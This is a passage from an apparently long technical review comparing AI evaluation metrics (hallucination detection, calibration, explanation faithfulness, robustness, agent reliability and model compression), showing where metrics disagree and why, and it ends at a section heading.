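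An older and larger comparison found that disagreement depends on the explanation method. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) applied 20 metrics to 17 methods for explaining models of images and three-dimensional data. For each method, it tested whether metrics of the same kind gave more similar ranks than random ranking would. On images, the metrics passed this test in a large majority of cases for three methods, but in only about 27% of cases for four others. Random ranks would pass about 10% of the time. Model type and dataset made little difference to the average disagreement. A researcher who tested metrics on just a few explanation methods could therefore conclude that the metrics agree well or badly, depending on which methods were included.

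### Factuality

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares six types of hallucination metric on text from 37 language models. The simplest count the words that an output shares with a reference answer or source document, and others compare meanings. Q² generates questions from the output and checks whether the source gives the same answers. The rest include trained classifiers, a language model acting as a judge, and an ensemble of several metrics. The paper calls the judge GPT-4, but it was the smaller GPT-4o mini.

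Kulkarni and colleagues compared the metrics with human judgement on five sets of older responses that already had labels, so these results don't come from the 37 models. The table shows scores for the judge and for Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue. The scores are weighted F1, which combines precision and recall, and random guessing would score between 0.50 and 0.56.

| Labelled responses | Critic | GPT-4o mini |
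|---|---|---|
| BEGIN, films | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| BEGIN, general topics | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| BEGIN, Wikipedia | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| HaluEval, questions | 0.53 | 0.66 |

Critic beat the judge on two sets but did no better than guessing on two others. The judge was more dependable, but its average of 0.74 still leaves many errors. Other metrics varied even more. The ensemble, measured on a different scale, scored 0.96 on one set and 0.42 on another, where the paper puts random guessing at 0.50.

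Kulkarni and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between the metrics, with significant agreement in only one of the sets. On the BEGIN responses, a trained evaluator of factual consistency had a moderate negative correlation with the judge.

Some of the apparent agreement was also spurious. On two sets, the consistency evaluator and a metric based on similarity of meaning were right about the same responses more than 80% of the time because both labelled every response a hallucination, and most of them were. Kappa's correction for chance is meant to expose this problem.

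The choice of metric also changed the conclusions about the 37 models. On one dialogue dataset, model size had a significant effect on hallucination when the judge scored the outputs, but not when Critic did. Google's Gemma models often declined to answer, so they scored low on similarity of meaning but high on Critic and the judge. The metrics disagree here because only some of them penalize declining, and more accurate measurement would not settle whether declining should count as a failure.

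*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines a more basic problem with word overlap by tracing its effect on hallucination detectors, which use signs such as a model's uncertainty to predict which answers are wrong. To test a detector, researchers need labeled answers, and they often get the labels from ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference. One common rule labels an answer a hallucination if its ROUGE-L score is below 0.3.

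If the reference answer is "Paris" and a model replies "The capital of France is Paris", one of the reply's six words matches, so precision is 1/6. Recall is 1 because the reply contains the whole reference. The F1 score is 2 × (1/6 × 1) / (1/6 + 1), or 0.286, so the rule labels this correct answer a hallucination. It would also reject any answer of more than six words when the reference is a single word.

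Many detectors scored worse when GPT-4o mini relabelled the same answers. The largest fall was for a detector based on perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to its own words. Its AUROC for a Mistral model's answers to real Google queries fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper calls this a drop of 45.9%, but that is a percentage of the lower figure, and the drop is 31% of the original. Some scores rose instead, including the perplexity detector's AUROC for a Llama model's answers to trivia questions, which went from 0.733 to 0.789.

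The order of the detectors also changed. For the Mistral model and the Google queries, the rankings of six detectors under the two sets of labels correlated at 0.54. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers to the same question vary in meaning, moved from fourth to first.

Three people assessed 200 of the answers, and they agreed more with the language model judge (0.723) than with ROUGE-L (0.142). The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods conflicted, so ROUGE-L would probably do better on an ordinary sample. But the Paris example suggests that its errors would still be systematic, so a larger sample would not average them out.

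Length can also make a poor detector look good. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that answers of more than 100 tokens (words or parts of words) consistently fell below the threshold, whether or not they were right. Several detectors also respond to length, and one detector's output had a correlation of 0.89 with the length of Mistral's answers. A detector that flags long answers can appear to recognise false ones when the labels also mark long answers as false. In one experiment, repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers several times raised a measured AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964, although this added no information.

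Replacing ROUGE-L with a language model judge removes much of this error, but the judge still needs a definition of hallucination. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two definitions that researchers often mix up. Under the first, a claim is a hallucination if the reference answer doesn't support it. Under the second, it is a hallucination only if it contradicts the reference or is both specific and false. If the reference is "Paris" and a model answers "Paris, which lies on the Seine", the answer is a hallucination under the first definition and correct under the second.

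Valjakka and colleagues had a person label 900 answers from three models under the second definition. A second person independently labelled 300 of the same answers, and the two agreed with a kappa of 0.808. Automatic methods agreed with the human labels substantially less than the two people agreed with each other, and many erred mainly by flagging correct answers.

The researchers then changed the definition in the judge's instructions. For most combinations of judge and answering model, asking the judge about factual correctness brought its labels closer to the human ones and made its errors less one-sided. This is better evidence of a definition's effect than Young's comparison, because the judge and the answers stayed the same. In tests with leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, capability alone didn't determine how strongly the first definition biased the labels, so a more capable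 judge was not a reliable substitute for the right instructions.

The same issue affects the judge in the study by Kulkarni and colleagues. The judge could choose from five verdicts, one of which was that the answer included everything in the reference and added consistent details. The researchers counted this verdict as a hallucination, even on TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are true. A correct TruthfulQA answer would therefore be counted as a hallucination if it added correct details. The judge's agreement with the human labels doesn't rule this out, because none of those labels were for TruthfulQA answers.

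### Confidence

Calibration measures don't test whether a system's stated confidence stays the same when a question is reworded, so a system can score well on them even if its confidence depends heavily on the wording.

Suppose a system answers 200 questions, each in two wordings. It gives the same answer both times, but its confidence sometimes changes.

| Questions | Confidence, first wording | Confidence, second wording | Right answers |
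|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70% | 70% | 45 |
| 50 | 30% | 30% | 5 |
| 50 | 70% | 30% | 25 |
| 50 | 30% | 70% | 25 |

With the first wording, the system states 70% confidence on 100 questions and gets 70 right, and states 30% on the other 100 and gets 30 right, so its ECE is 0. The second wording gives the same totals, so the ECE, AUROC and Brier score don't change. But confidence changes by 40 percentage points on half of the questions. If a hospital sent every case with confidence below 50% to a doctor, rewording the note would change, for half of the patients, whether a doctor reviewed their case.

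A calibrated system can also break the rules of probability. The confidence it assigns to a claim and to the claim's denial should add up to 100%. Suppose it judges 200 such pairs, each with exactly one true statement. In 100 pairs, it assigns 70% to one statement and 30% to the other, and the 70% statement is true 90 times. It assigns 70% to both statements in 50 pairs and 30% to both in the other 50. Altogether, 140 of the 200 statements at 70% are true (90 + 50), and so are 60 of the 200 at 30% (10 + 50). The expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore 0, although the confidences in half of the pairs add up to 140% or 60%.

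ECE stays at 0 in both examples because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Fixing the instability in the first example would make ECE worse. If the system averaged its confidence over the two wordings, it would state 50% on the unstable questions, matching its accuracy on them. It would still state 70% and 30% on the others, where its accuracy is 90% and 10%. ECE would rise from 0 to 0.10, while the Brier score would improve from 0.21 to 0.19. A developer who looked only at ECE would therefore reject the change, even though it makes the system's confidence steadier and more informative.

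Calibration and the stability of confidence are different properties, so neither measure is wrong in these examples. A test of whether users can rely on stated confidence therefore needs a calibration measure, the same questions asked in different wordings, and some pairs of contradictory claims.

### What could settle a disagreement

Scoring the same outputs in several ways shows that measures disagree, but finding out which is right takes an independent standard. For factuality, human labels can often serve as that standard, since people can look up whether a claim is true, but the labels depend on the definition the annotators follow. Valjakka and colleagues' two annotators agreed closely, which shows that people can apply the second definition consistently. A developer of a tool for summarising medical records might still have good reason to prefer the first.

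Human labels would settle less for written reasoning. Young had none and suggests collecting them for a sample of cases. People could probably agree on whether a piece of reasoning mentions a hint, and perhaps on whether it presents the hint as a reason. But they would be reading the same text as the classifiers, and that text may not show what led the model to its answer.

Without a standard, agreement between measures proves little, as the COMPAS example showed. Klein and colleagues describe a similar case, in which three metrics of an explanation's simplicity agreed almost perfectly on images. Yet all three rated certain methods as complex even though their image maps looked more focused and less noisy than others. Klein and colleagues suspect this is because each metric treats pixels separately and ignores whether the important ones lie close together.

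The five faithfulness metrics that agreed in the study of document models may also share an assumption. Saifullah and colleagues found that occlusion was the most faithful method overall. Occlusion replaces one part of the input at a time with a neutral value and records how the model's score changes. Many of the metrics also replace parts of the input and record the change in score, and the study used the same neutral values for the metrics as for the explanations. Occlusion may well be the best method, but its resemblance to the metrics also gave it an advantage. Repeating the comparison with different neutral values in the metrics would help show how much of its lead comes from that resemblance.

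## Comparisons across many models

Researchers measure several properties, such as stability, calibration, factuality and explanation faithfulness, in many models and check whether the models rank similarly on each. If they usually did, a hospital could test a model for one property and infer the rest. So far the rankings agree for some pairs of properties but not others, and the result often changes with the set of models.

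### Nine properties of image classifiers

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest such comparisons. It measures nine properties of 326 publicly available models, all of which sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images.

| Property | How they measured it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of ordinary images classified correctly |
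| Adversarial robustness | Accuracy after tiny changes calculated to mislead the model, divided by ordinary accuracy |
| Corruption robustness | Accuracy on images with faults such as poor contrast, divided by ordinary accuracy |
| New-domain robustness | Accuracy on sketches, silhouettes and other styles, divided by ordinary accuracy |
| Calibration error | Average of ECE and a variant with bins that adapt to the data |
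| Class balance | How evenly accuracy and confidence are spread over the categories |
| Object focus | How little accuracy falls when the background comes from another category |
| Shape bias | How often the model follows shape when shape and texture conflict, as in a cat with an elephant's skin |
| Size | Number of parameters, the values a model learns in training |

Most of the desirable properties rise together. More accurate models tend to have better class balance and object focus, and to be more robust to attacks and new domains. Training data probably accounts for part of this. Hesse and colleagues compared 16 transformers (a common type of neural network) trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories with 16 trained on a much larger version. The models trained on the larger dataset had higher average accuracy (84% vs. 81%), higher corruption robustness (0.75 vs. 0.69) and lower calibration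 error (0.0027 vs. 0.0046). Only their adversarial robustness was clearly worse (0.17 vs. 0.21). A model with more training data would therefore look better on several measures, even if none of those properties affected the others.

Calibration is the main exception. Hesse and colleagues report that calibration error correlated significantly with only three other properties: new-domain robustness, class balance and shape bias. With 326 models, a rank correlation of about 0.11 is significant at the 5% level, so calibration's relations with the remaining properties must be weak. The paper is inconsistent about accuracy, because an appendix reports a significant tendency for more accurate models to be better calibrated.

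Even the three significant correlations may be due in large part to one kind of model. Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, had an average calibration error of 0.0337, against 0.0044 for comparable standard models. They also scored higher on the three properties that correlate with calibration error: new-domain robustness (1.00 against 0.56), class balance (0.90 against 0.79) and shape bias (0.56 against 0.35).

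Adversarial robustness was not significantly related to corruption robustness (p = 0.84) or new-domain robustness (p = 0.15). With this many models, those p-values correspond to rank correlations of only about 0.01 and 0.08, positive or negative. Although all three measures are called robustness, a model's performance under attack would barely help predict its performance on blurred photographs or sketches.

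The near-zero figures also combine two opposite patterns. Among convolutional networks, an older type of image model, those with higher adversarial robustness were less robust to corruption and new domains, but only when trained on the smaller dataset. Transformers with higher adversarial robustness were more robust to both. Liu and colleagues had earlier reported a positive relation. Both results are correct for the models they describe, since Hesse and colleagues obtained correlations of 0.65 with corruption robustness and 0.69 with new-domain robustness when they restricted their data to a set of models similar to Liu's.

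### A matched comparison of adversarial training

Comparing versions of the same model removes some of these differences. Hesse and colleagues compared 11 standard models with versions that had undergone adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause errors.

| Property | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.12 | 0.52 |
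| Corruption robustness | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| New-domain robustness | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.0056 | 0.0068 |
| Class balance | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Object focus | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Shape bias | 0.29 | 0.72 |

Only the differences in accuracy, adversarial robustness and shape bias were significant at the 5% level. Hesse and colleagues also count new-domain robustness among the improvements, but they measure it as a ratio to ordinary accuracy, which fell. Multiplying the average ratio by the average accuracy suggests that the standard models classified about 49% of the images from new domains correctly (0.60 × 0.82), and the adversarially trained ones about 47%. By the same calculation, accuracy under attack rose from about 10% to 38%.

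The effect of adversarial training on calibration is unclear. Grabinski and colleagues found that it improves calibration, and Hesse and colleagues reproduced this with three older networks, whose average ECE fell from 0.27 to 0.09. In the 11 pairs, calibration error rose instead, although the difference was significant only at a lenient 20% threshold. Hesse and colleagues attribute the conflict to the choice of models. But they used ECE alone for the three networks and their combined measure for the 11 pairs, so the change of measure may also have contributed.

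A1, a training recipe that runs for 600 passes through the data and includes several modern refinements, shows a much sharper trade-off. Across 19 models, it raised adversarial robustness from 0.12 to 0.47 but cut corruption robustness from 0.50 to 0.06 and new-domain robustness from 0.52 to 0.31. When Hesse and colleagues repeated the adversarial test with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, A1 raised adversarial robustness only from 0.03 to 0.05.

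### Combining nine properties into one score

Users often want a single ranking, so Hesse and colleagues also combined the nine properties into the QUBA score. They express each result as the number of standard deviations above or below the average model, reverse the sign for calibration error and size, and take a weighted average. The three kinds of robustness have weights of 1/3 each, object focus and shape bias 1/2 each, and the other four properties 1 each. A model's size therefore counts as much as its calibration or all three kinds of robustness together.

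A model can have a high overall score and still be weak on one property. Hiera-B-Plus ranks second of the 326 models, even though its calibration error of 0.0130 is more than three times that of the leader, EVA02-B/14. ResNet50, a popular older network, ranks only 214th, but its calibration error of 0.0021 is lower than that of any model in the top five. A hospital that sends low-confidence cases to a doctor might reasonably prefer ResNet50's confidence scores over Hiera-B-Plus's.

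Hesse and colleagues tested other weights by doubling the weight of one property, or one group of properties, at a time. The top five models stayed fairly similar, except that the Hiera models moved to the top when class balance counted double.

Switching to AutoAttack as the measure of adversarial robustness made far more difference. Adversarially trained models with accuracy of only 73% to 77% replaced all five of the top models. Most models score close to zero under AutoAttack, with an average of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.03. The standard deviation is calculated without the top and bottom tenth of models, so the few that resist the attacks don't increase it. The new leader's score of 0.72 is about 23 standard deviations above average. Adversarial robustness has only one-eighteenth of the total weight, but it still contributes roughly 1.3 of the leader's 1.45 points.

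Hesse and colleagues conclude that AutoAttack doesn't suit their benchmark, and note that different weights would fix the problem. The same problem can affect any score built from standard deviations. When nearly all models fail a test, the few that pass can rank first overall because of that test alone, whatever weight the designers meant it to have.

### AI agents

Rabanser and colleagues asked which aspects of reliability have improved as AI agents have become more accurate. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which involves web browsing and handling files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. They did each task five times and rated their own confidence afterwards.

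| Property | Newer models compared with older ones |
|---|---|
| Calibration | Noticeably better |
| Separating successes from failures (AUROC) | Generally better on τ-bench; no better on GAIA, and worse for some of the newest |
| Consistency of outcomes | Still low, with little improvement |
| Robustness to reworded instructions | Modestly better, with large differences between models |
| Robustness to tool failures and changed data formats | Already near the maximum for most models |
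| Safety | Fewer violations |

On GAIA, newer models' average confidence was closer to their success rate, but their confidence on individual tasks was no better a guide to which ones had failed. A company that used this confidence to decide which of an agent's answers to check would have gained little from the better calibration.

Some of the measured calibration error comes from the benchmark. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 original τ-bench airline tasks, including wrong answer keys. An agent that correctly solves a task with a wrong answer key and reports high confidence is marked wrong, so it appears overconfident. Restricting the analysis to the other 26 tasks improved predictability and safety scores for almost every agent, but not consistency or robustness. Errors in an answer key can make accuracy and calibration appear linked because they lower the measured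 values of both.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, and so vary more from one run to the next. Smaller models might instead score well on consistency because they fail more tasks on every run. A small model's consistency would be of much use to a buyer only under the first explanation.

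Agents were also more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. On GAIA's harder tasks, the cost of a run was less predictable for most models, partly because Gemini and many Claude models took more actions.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out because the most serious violations are rare and an average would hide them. They recommend treating safety as a condition that an agent must meet, whatever its other scores. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations, which runs from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for the worst. An agent that did something catastrophic in 1% of tasks would score 0.99. If safety were one of four equally weighted parts, those violations would lower the agent's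 overall score by only 0.0025, which a tiny gain in consistency would offset.

The safety score has a milder form of the same weakness. An agent that committed minor violations in 4% of tasks would also score 0.99. To tell the two agents apart, a reader needs the frequency and severity of violations separately, and Rabanser and colleagues report both. They used a language model to identify the violations, which adds some error. The most common violation on τ-bench was getting an amount of money wrong, such as an incorrect refund.

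### Multimodal models

*Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 models that accept both images and text. Its benchmark, MultiTrust-X, has 32 tasks covering two aspects each of truthfulness, robustness, safety, fairness and privacy. The overall trustworthiness score is the average of the ten aspect scores, from 0 to 100.

Trustworthiness and general capability had a Pearson correlation of 0.69, which measures how closely the scores fit a straight line. Squaring 0.69 gives 0.48, so differences in capability statistically account for about half of the variation in trustworthiness scores.

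The ten aspects were much less closely related to one another. Truthfulness, handling of toxic content and awareness of privacy correlated to some extent, but most other pairs correlated only weakly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these three are related because they all rely on recognising what is in an image. For example, a model can't identify a bank card in a photograph as private if it can't read the card.

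GLM-4v-9B and Qwen-VL-Plus have almost the same overall score, 63.9 and 63.5, but differ widely on individual measures. GLM-4v-9B scored 71 on resistance to adversarial attacks, compared with 37 for Qwen-VL-Plus, but only 38 on avoiding biased preferences, compared with 83. Someone choosing between the two would want GLM-4v-9B to filter content that people might deliberately disguise, but would have good reason to avoid it for helping to assess job applicants.

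MultiTrust-X doesn't measure calibration or explanation faithfulness, and the newest models it tests, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024. Its results are stronger evidence that a model can do well on one aspect of trustworthiness and poorly on another than of how large these differences are in current models.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 current models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 prompts, grouped into families of four similar questions.

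The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, and none failed a whole family. But when Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right on repeated tries and across all the variants in a family, those five averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored the 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

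Requiring all four answers to be right explains much of the fall from about 97% to 86%. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right only 89% of the time. The lower figure still matters to a user who needs every answer to be right. But it combines accuracy with consistency, so a model could improve on it and still get worse on the agent study's outcome consistency.

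Kelly and colleagues also report a "reliability gap" for each model: the share of families where the model got at least one answer right minus the share where it was consistently right. The gap ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. In the 12 models they present as representative, the first share was between 98.5% and 100%, so the gap adds almost no information beyond the consistency score.

The questions are also a biased sample of easy ones. Each family is based on a question that at least one of five earlier models got wrong at least once in four tries. This kept the exam from being too easy, but it means the scores don't show how often models fail on simple questions in general. It may also put other models from the same developers at a disadvantage, if a developer's models tend to make the same mistakes.

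### Factuality and calibration in language models

Researchers don't yet seem to have published a correlation matrix for factuality and calibration in hundreds of language models, which would be the natural counterpart to the image study. The closest studies involve few models or measure something slightly different from calibration.

*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) compared eight models. Those with lower entropy, which concentrate probability on fewer possible outputs, got better reliability ratings from a language model judge (a rank correlation of −0.73 between entropy and rating) and had lower hallucination rates (0.72). But low entropy shows only that a model is confident, not that its confidence matches its accuracy. Entropy also fell as models got larger, so size may explain both results.

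*HalluCXR* (2026) measured hallucination in six models that interpret chest X-rays, and calibration in five of them. GPT-5.1 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.41 and LLaVA-NeXT had 0.28, so a radiologist could not safely rely on either model's stated confidence. Five models are too few to show whether the better-calibrated ones hallucinate less.

The choice of calibration measure could also determine the result. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025) tested three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 on judging how two sentences are logically related.

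| Llama 2 model | ECE (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.013 | 0.22 |
| 13 billion parameters | 0.055 | 0.19 |
| 70 billion parameters | 0.110 | 0.17 |

ECE ranks the smallest model first, while the Brier score, which reflects accuracy as well as calibration, ranks it last. If larger models are more factual, factuality would appear to correlate with worse calibration under ECE but better calibration under the Brier score. Any future matrix would need to include both measures, and preferably AUROC too.

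Two measures of factuality agreed fairly well in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026). Across 14 models, those that made fewer false statements when describing people, places and other entities in Chinese also tended to be better at finding false passages in existing text (a rank correlation of 0.74). The paper suggests that both tasks depend on how many facts a model remembers. The agreement is some evidence of convergent validity, although remembering more facts would also raise scores on many tests of general knowledge.

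*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) measured consistency and a form of calibration in nine language models. Each model received a set of predicted probabilities, such as estimates of flood risk, and had to choose one phrase for how likely the event was and another for how certain the prediction was. GPT-5.4 chose the same phrases every time, for a perfect consistency score of 1. Its calibration score was 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty, because it used a few moderate phrases however precise the prediction was. Qwen3-32B had the second-best calibration score for likelihood, at 0.78, but was among the three least consistent models.

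"Calibration" in that study means that a model uses stronger phrases for larger numbers. The study doesn't measure how often the model's own answers are right, so its results don't fill the gap. The results also depend on the definition of certainty. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues measured certainty by the variance of the prediction instead of the size of the hypothetical sample behind it, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57.

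### Why correlations between models can mislead

Most of these studies include too few models to estimate correlations precisely. The correlation of 0.72 between entropy and hallucination in eight models is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.95. The range is about 0.33 to 0.92 for the 14 models in the factuality comparison, and about 0.44 to 0.84 for the 30 models in MultiTrust-X. With 15 models, as in the agent study, two unrelated properties would show a rank correlation stronger than 0.5 in either direction about one time in twenty.

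These ranges assume that the models are independent, which they aren't. The 15 agents came from three developers, and models from one developer often share training data and methods. Rabanser and colleagues note that Claude models were especially well calibrated. If a developer's models are all similar, the study in effect compares three developers. Three developers can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated properties would put them in the same order one time in six. The 326 image classifiers also include many sizes and versions of the same designs, so their p-values overstate the certainty.

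Release dates can create correlations too. Newer agents were better calibrated and committed fewer violations, so calibration and safety would correlate across models even if developers had improved them by separate means. Comparing models released at about the same time would show whether the correlation remains.

Ceiling effects cause the opposite problem, because a test that nearly every model passes can't reveal a correlation that exists. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026), four models solved all 52 standard engineering problems but differed in how often they rejected a problem with a false premise. Because their accuracy on the standard set was identical, it can't correlate with anything. On a harder set of 25 problems, scores ranged from 0 to 25, but the seven best models all solved at least 22. A score of 23 out of 25 is compatible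 with a true success rate of 75% to 98%, so even the harder set couldn't rank them.

Researchers can also mistake a difference between models for a pattern within them. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to identify a teenager's writing and state their confidence. Average confidence ranged from 62% to 88% across the models, but within each model, confidence was only weakly related to accuracy. Three models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, gave higher confidence when they were wrong. Pooling all the answers might produce a correlation between confidence and accuracy merely because a more accurate model happened to state higher confidence.

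The reverse mistake is to apply a result found within individual models to a comparison between models. *MetaFaith* (2025) reports that ECE and the Brier score were only weakly related to how well a model's wording reflects its internal confidence. Most of the correlations, calculated across datasets for each model separately, were weaker than 0.25. They show that a model's wording can reflect its confidence well on datasets where the model is poorly calibrated, but not whether wording reflects confidence better in models that are better calibrated.

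### Pairs without a direct comparison

Stability, calibration, factuality and explanation faithfulness form six pairs. Only stability and calibration have a large comparison, and that is for image classifiers.

| Pair | Closest comparison between models | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stability and calibration | Hesse and colleagues (326 image classifiers); Rabanser and colleagues (15 agents) | A large set of language models |
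| Stability and factuality | Zhang and colleagues (30 multimodal models) | Current models, and consistency between identical runs |
| Calibration and factuality | *HalluCXR* (5 models with both measures) | Enough models to estimate a correlation |
| Explanation faithfulness and stability | None | Any direct comparison |
| Explanation faithfulness and calibration | None | Any direct comparison |
| Explanation faithfulness and factuality | None | Any direct comparison |

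*MetaFaith* and the Llama 2 study don't measure whether explanations are faithful to how a model works. *MetaFaith* uses "faithful" for wording that matches a model's confidence. The Llama 2 study measured calibration and used explanations to check whether models of different sizes rely on the same parts of the input, but two models' explanations can match even if both are wrong about how the models work.

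Hesse and colleagues left explainability out of their nine properties because a score would depend on the explanation method as well as the model. That is a good reason for image classifiers, which don't produce explanations, but it applies less to language models that write out their reasoning, because the hint test scores each model directly. Young has run that test on 12 models that anyone can download, so another team could measure the same models' calibration, factuality and consistency.

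The study would need more than 12 models. With 12, only a rank correlation above about 0.59 would be statistically significant, so the study could easily miss a moderate relation. It would also have to report results for both of Young's definitions of acknowledging a hint, since some models rank very differently under the two.

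## Experiments that change one property and measure the others

More accurate image classifiers tend to be more robust, but perhaps only because their developers trained them on more data. An experiment can test such an explanation by changing a single model and measuring it before and after. If the change improves one score and leaves another unchanged, the first is a poor substitute for the second, even if the two correlate strongly across models. The evidence is stronger when less else about the model changed.

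### Temperature scaling

The clearest example is temperature scaling, which changes a model's confidence without changing its answers. A classifier gives each option a raw score, then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same constant, called the temperature (2 here), before the scores are turned into probabilities.

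| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| Raw score divided by 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| New probability | 63% | 23% | 14% |

The model's answer is A both times, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order. Suppose the model produces this pattern of scores on 100 questions and gets 63 right. Scaling cuts its ECE from 0.21 to almost 0, but its accuracy stays at 63% because the same 37 answers are wrong.

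Guo, Pleiss and colleagues popularised temperature scaling in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They chose the temperature that gave the correct answers the highest likelihood on a separate set of labelled examples. This reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.5% to 1.3% for one network that sorts small photographs into 100 categories. They also saw accuracy and calibration move in opposite directions during training. Late in the training of a similar network, the error rate fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the network's probabilities got worse.

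More flexible corrections can change a model's answers. Matrix scaling, which Guo and colleagues also tried, has a separate weight for every pair of categories, and it raised the first network's ECE to 25.5%. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only linear correction that never changes a model's answers.

Temperature scaling can change AUROC a little when there are three or more options, because it can change the order of the model's confidences across questions. Using a temperature of 2 is equivalent to taking the square root of each probability and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. For example, a model might give the options 73%, 27% and 0% on one question and 75%, 12.5% and 12.5% on another. Before scaling, it is more confident on the second question. After scaling, it is more confident on the first, at 62% compared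 with 55%.

When questions have only two options, changing the temperature can't reverse how two answers rank by confidence. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) applied different temperatures to two language models' saved scores on yes-or-no questions about whether one thing directly causes another. Higher temperatures lowered both the ECE and the Brier score of Gemma-31B, which had been overconfident. AUROC barely changed, and all the wrong answers remained wrong.

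This assumes that the model gives its top-scoring answer. Language models often choose at random in proportion to the probabilities instead, and users raise the temperature to get more varied text. In the three-option example, a model that chooses this way would pick A 84% of the time before scaling and 63% afterwards, so its answers would become less consistent.

### Compression

Developers compress models to run them on cheaper hardware. Pruning sets some of a model's weights (its learned values) to zero, and quantization stores the weights with fewer bits. Developers want both methods to leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so any change in a trustworthiness score is a side effect.

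*Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested several models pruned with Wanda, a method in which the network's activity on sample text is used to decide which weights to remove. The unstructured version can remove any weight, while the 4:8 version must remove at least four of every eight neighbouring weights, a pattern that some chips can process faster. The table shows the results for Gemma-1.1-7B, with higher being better for all scores.

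| | Original | Unstructured | 4:8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 82.2% | 80.9% | 74.9% |
| Privacy | 60.1% | 56.9% | 52.7% |
| Robustness | 68.9% | 64.4% | 63.6% |
| Fairness | 44.7% | 29.8% | 54.5% |
| Average | 64.0% | 58.0% | 61.4% |

Fairness fell by 15 points under the unstructured version and rose by 10 under the 4:8 version, although both measure the importance of weights in the same way. The 4:8 model does worse than the unstructured one on everything else, so its higher average is due only to fairness. A developer who looked only at the average would choose the 4:8 model, even though it handles private information worse.

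A stricter version of the pruning method Wanda raised Llama-3.1-8B's fairness score from 36.0% to 72.0%, but lowered its ethics score from 81.3% to 59.6% and its robustness score from 71.6% to 47.3%. Pruning probably did not make the model fairer in any useful sense. Part of the fairness test checks whether a model takes sides on subjective questions, and a badly damaged model may do so less because its answers are less coherent. The scores are also reported without error bars, so some of the changes could be noise.

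Quantization did less damage. Storing the weights of Qwen2.5-7B in 4 bits changed each of the four scores by at most about 2.5 points. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend quantizing a larger model rather than pruning one or training a small one from scratch.

An earlier study, *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), found more cause for concern when it quantized the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat with two common methods, AWQ and GPTQ. At 8 bits, nearly all scores held up. At 4 bits, accuracy on a broad test of knowledge still barely changed under either method, but GPTQ cut robustness to adversarial text by more than 10%, while AWQ improved it.

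Some of these drops reflect refusals and unusable answers, which the robustness test counts as errors. On unfamiliar inputs, GPTQ's score dropped at 3 bits mainly because the model refused more often, and at 4 bits mainly because it gave poor answers to questions beyond its knowledge. Both failures lower the same score, but they need different remedies.

The two studies also disagree about which method is safer. Lin and colleagues usually got better results with GPTQ, and Lu and colleagues with AWQ. They used different models and benchmarks, so a developer can't assume that either recommendation will hold for another model.

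### Adapting a model to a new task

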